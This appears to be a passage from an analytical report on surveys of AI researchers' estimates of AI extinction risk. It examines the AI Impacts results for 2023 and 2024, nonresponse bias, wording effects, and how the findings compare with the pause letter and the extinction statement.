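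AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers nearly identical questions since 2016, so their answers can be compared over time. An earlier survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They gave about a one-in-three chance that very capable AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The survey did not separate extinction from other bad outcomes, so a respondent who feared only mass unemployment could have given the same answer as one who feared extinction.

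In October 2023, AI Impacts asked more directly how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Besides this general version, a second asked about the same outcome if it came from people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third added a limit of 100 years. Each participant saw only one version, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median of the 1,321 answers to the general version was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

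AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% (2,052 people) replied. AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

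Opinion probably changed less than the median, which doubled in 14 months. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, already gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people choose 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a respondent who thought AI might take control but keep humans alive could have answered 50% and still disagreed with a sentence about extinction. Therefore, at most 51% of the researchers who answered give extinction alone a chance of 10% or more.

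The survey also doesn't represent everyone who works on AI. AI Impacts found participants through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less at these conferences, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. This may matter because company researchers seem to see some risks differently. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The sample was small, and one of the interviewers, David Krueger, had initiated the extinction statement.

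### Wording and the people who did not reply

It is hard to know how much thought respondents put into their answers about extinction. The two narrower versions of the AI Impacts question should produce lower answers than the general one. But if AI Impacts used the same three versions in 2024 as in 2023, the answers were about the same on average, with a mean of 18.2% across all three versions and 18.3% for the general one. Many respondents may have been expressing a rough level of worry instead of estimating how likely one specific outcome was.

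Another pair of questions shows how much wording can matter. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers thought there was a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2098. The two events are not identical, but a gap of 56 years is difficult to explain except by how people understood the questions.

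Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that merely asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. Sceptics who take part can answer zero, but if many refuse because they dislike the questions, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to criticism of the surveys and argues that people underrate the surveys' methods because of misunderstandings.

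In their journal article on the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about traits the researchers could look up for everyone they invited. They could not check whether people worried about AI were more likely to reply, because they did not know what non-respondents believed.

We can calculate how much difference this might make. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined that people concerned about the risk were three times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. If s is the share of respondents who are concerned and r is how many times likelier they are to reply, then the true share in the field is:

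s / [s + r × (1 − s)]

Christiano started from 40% of respondents and estimated that the true share would be about 20%. If concerned people were three times as likely to reply as others, the formula gives 18% for that survey and 26% for the later one, in which the share of respondents was 51%. If the people who were *not* concerned had been three times as likely to reply, the true share in the later survey would be about 76%.

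Lists of signatures have the same problem, and it is probably much worse. AI Impacts invited every researcher in its sample, and about one in ten replied, whereas the extinction list has only about four physicists and astronomers for every 10,000 members of the American Physical Society.

Roughly 760 respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. They make up about 4% of everyone invited, which is the minimum share holding that view even if every researcher who gave no usable answer thought the chance was lower. This minimum doesn't depend on who chose to reply, but it does assume that respondents meant what they answered. The corresponding minimum for physicists, based on the list of signatories, is about a hundred times smaller and also assumes that all the physicists who signed believed the statement.

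### Comparing the answers with the texts

The roughly 760 AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance outnumber the approximately 690 signatories, from every profession, on the October 2024 copy of the extinction list. Some of these researchers almost certainly signed, but most people in AI who see a substantial risk cannot have done so. Some may have found it hard to voice such concerns in public, as the Center for AI Safety suggests, and others may never have seen the statement.

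The December 2024 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers also contains questions that roughly match the requests in each of the three documents. The table compares the requests with the researchers' answers.

| Document | What the text supports | Closest survey question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | More research on keeping AI beneficial | How much should society invest in AI safety research? | 72% wanted more or much more |
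| Pause letter | A pause of at least six months for the most powerful systems | Which global pace of development would make you most optimistic about the next five years? | 34% slower, 29% the current pace, 34% faster |
| Extinction statement | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | How likely is extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 51% gave at least 10% |

Most of the respondents supported what the 2015 letter asked for, so its long list of AI researchers gives roughly the right impression of the field. The pause letter gives the wrong impression, because as many researchers preferred faster development as slower, and only 9% chose "much slower", up from 5% in the previous survey. These answers date from 2024, so more researchers may want a slowdown now. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, nearly 40% said development of the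 most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But even a random sample this small could be off by about ten percentage points, so the share who want a slowdown may not have changed.

Many researchers therefore think there is a real chance of disaster but do not want AI progress to slow down. The AI company heads who signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter had commercial reasons for that combination, but it is apparently also common among researchers who publish at conferences. Some may think the cures and wealth from faster progress are worth the danger, while others may doubt that a slowdown would reduce the risk.

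For the extinction statement, the comparison depends on how high someone's estimate must be before they would call the risk a global priority. If everyone's threshold were 25%, 26% of the respondents would agree with the statement. If it were 10%, 51% would. Many people might agree at 1% or less, which would make support higher still. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and considers that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

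Some signatories have published estimates far above the survey's median. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes signatories who put the chance of doom at 50%, at 70% (Daniel Kokotajlo) and at more than 80% (Dan Hendrycks, who organised the statement). Hendrycks said his figure had been about 20% two years earlier, and his signature would have looked the same then. The site collects such quotations to support the book's argument, so they don't show what the average signatory believes. Bruce Schneier also signed, though he did not think AI posed any risk of extinction.

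In one survey, the same people gave both a probability and their opinion of the statement. Before the Harvard talk at which 93% of the audience agreed with the extinction sentence, Kestin and Soares also asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The average answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of this difference, but Kestin and Soares had also added a note to the question about development continuing "unimpeded". Somebody who expects governments to step in before a disaster could give a high answer to their version and a low one to the original. Their study shows that a very worried audience will endorse the sentence almost unanimously. To translate signatures into probabilities, we would also need to know how many people with an estimate of 1% or 2% would endorse it, and we can't learn that from this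 study.

### Worry about extinction and worry about other things

AI researchers worry more about the spread of false information than about extinction. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, including deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and about 70% for both dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian governments using it to control their populations. Only 46% were as concerned about a very powerful AI with the wrong goals.

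Portfolio also describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This is compatible with half of researchers giving extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, because people can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something else. Many of the pause letter's early signatories likewise told the MIT students that they cared more about harm AI was already doing.

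Experts in machine learning are not necessarily experts on this risk either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Their estimates may be less informed than their job titles suggest. A physicist who has read widely about the subject could have a better-founded view than a machine learning researcher who hasn't.

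### Fields that the surveys leave out

All of these surveys except the 2022 tournament covered AI researchers, AI experts, forecasters, the public or the audience of one talk. None gives a figure for physicists, biologists or doctors in general, so we can't tell whether the 18 physicists and astronomers on the extinction list come from a profession as worried as the AI researchers.

Whether AI experts or the public are more worried about AI depends on the question, so assuming that other scientists fall somewhere between them doesn't tell us whether those scientists are more or less worried than the experts. The public gave a large AI disaster by 2050 a lower chance than the experts did, and it also tends to expect slower progress. Yet in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio also cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next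 twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. A biologist who shared the public's outlook might therefore expect slower progress in AI than an expert does and also view it less favorably.
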